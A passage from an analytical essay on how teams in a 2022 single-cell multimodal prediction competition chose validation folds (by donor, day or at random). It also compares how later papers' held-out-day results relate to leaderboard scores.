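The accounts can be reconciled in at least two ways. First, 0.004 was a large gap in this competition. Hoffer-Hawlik and colleagues report that the top public entries scored between 0.815 and 0.816, and the fourth-place team's seven models for the protein task ranged only from 0.891 to 0.897. A participant looking for gains of 0.001 could well have called a loss of 0.004 much worse. Second, Fedorov may have compared squared errors, which reflect a shift in protein levels that a correlation within each cell does not.

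It is also possible that Fedorov's trees really did predict the woman poorly while the fourth-place team's networks did not. Trees cannot predict values beyond those in their training data, and he trained them on individual genes selected for their importance, some of which may behave differently in women. He gives no figures for the folds, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. But the fourth-place results make it unlikely that a female donor was hard to predict for every good model.

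### Other entries and later papers

Few write-ups describe their folds. The README for the winning entry's code, shu65's *open-problems-multimodal*, lists the commands for training on each task but not how the data were divided. Granados and colleagues describe the second-place method as a blend of "per-fold averaged outputs" from two kinds of neural network, but they do not describe the folds either.

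Hoffer-Hawlik and colleagues trained on 85% of the protein-task cells, split those cells into three folds by donor, and tested on the other 15%. Their best model had a correlation of 0.878, above the winner's leaderboard scores. They rightly declined to call their model better than the winner's. Their test cells came from the same donors and days as their training cells. They cited the later day of the private test set as a likely reason for the gap.

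Two members of that group returned to the data in *Robust Multi-Omics Prediction (RoMOP) for RNA Expression & Protein Surface Levels* (Abessera and Chappat, 2023) and held out a day. For the gene task, they trained on days 2, 3 and 4 and tested on day 7. Ordinary linear regression had a correlation of 0.676 on the training days and 0.643 on day 7. They had no day 7 outcomes for the protein task, so they trained on days 2 and 3 and tested on day 4.

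Their tuning for the gene task did not match this test. They grouped cells by donor and day together, which tests how well a model predicts a missing donor-day block. They also report twelve folds, from four days and three donors. Setting aside day 7, the test day, should leave three days and nine folds, so unless the number is a mistake, they used data from the test day to choose the settings. The harm was probably small, since the models were linear and nearly all scored about the same.

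Tang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Cell Multimodal Prediction via Transformers*, also used day 4 as a stand-in for day 7. Their model, scMoFormer, is a neural network that combines gene activity with a database of known interactions between proteins, and it came 24th of 1,221 in the competition. For the paper, they tested on the 28,145 cells from day 4 and divided the 42,843 cells from days 2 and 3 at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. The validation cells therefore came from the same days as the training cells, while the test cells came from a new day. This was true for all the models they compared, of which scMoFormer had the highest correlation, 0.886 against 0.878 for the next best. They report a standard deviation of about 0.001 over five runs on the same split, which leaves out any variation between days or donors.

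Their test is also narrower than the competition's. The same three donors supplied the cells for days 2, 3 and 4, so the test includes no new donors.

| Work on the protein task | Folds for tuning | Test cells | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-place team | By donor | Each held-out donor | 0.897 |
| Hoffer-Hawlik and colleagues | By donor | 15% of cells, same donors and days | 0.878 |
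| Abessera and Chappat | Not stated | Day 4, same donors | 0.90 |
| Tang and colleagues | Random | Day 4, same donors | 0.886 |

Holding out day 4 seems to have made prediction almost no harder. The closest comparison is between two sets of gradient-boosted trees from the overlapping Columbia teams, which used similar features. The trees tested on known days had a correlation of 0.878 and a mean squared error of 2.75, while those tested on day 4 had 0.89 and 2.70, although they had trained on fewer cells. The teams chose their settings separately, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that day 4 was an easy test, perhaps because it comes one day after the last training day. A correlation of about 0.89 on day 4 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would forecast three days ahead.

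Preprocessing affected the correlation far more than the day did. When Abessera and Chappat kept the genes that encode the target proteins as separate features and changed how they compressed the rest, their linear model's correlation on day 4 rose from 0.74 to 0.88.

### Limits of a single competition

The competition had one unseen donor and, for each task, one unseen day. A different unseen donor might have changed the public scores and the order of the teams, and a different last day might have changed the private scores.

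The write-ups also do not show how much the choice of folds inflated the estimates, because none reports training one model under random, donor and day folds and comparing the three estimates with the private score. The teams' ranks do not isolate the effect of the folds, because their models and features differed too. Most of the write-ups come from teams that did well, and a team that validated by day and ranked low had less reason to publish one.

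A high rank may not even show which method is best for similar data. The benchmark by Granados and colleagues covers the 2022 data, the 2021 competition's data and both directions of prediction. In it, the method that won in 2022 scored below a linear model and nearest-neighbour regression on mean correlation per cell. It ranked last on root mean squared error, below random predictions. The poor error result is partly an artefact, because the competition's metric ignored scale and a model built for it can be far off in absolute terms. The benchmark is also missing 12% of the method's results. Even so, the method's lead in 2022 was measured with only one metric, on one hidden donor and one later day per task.
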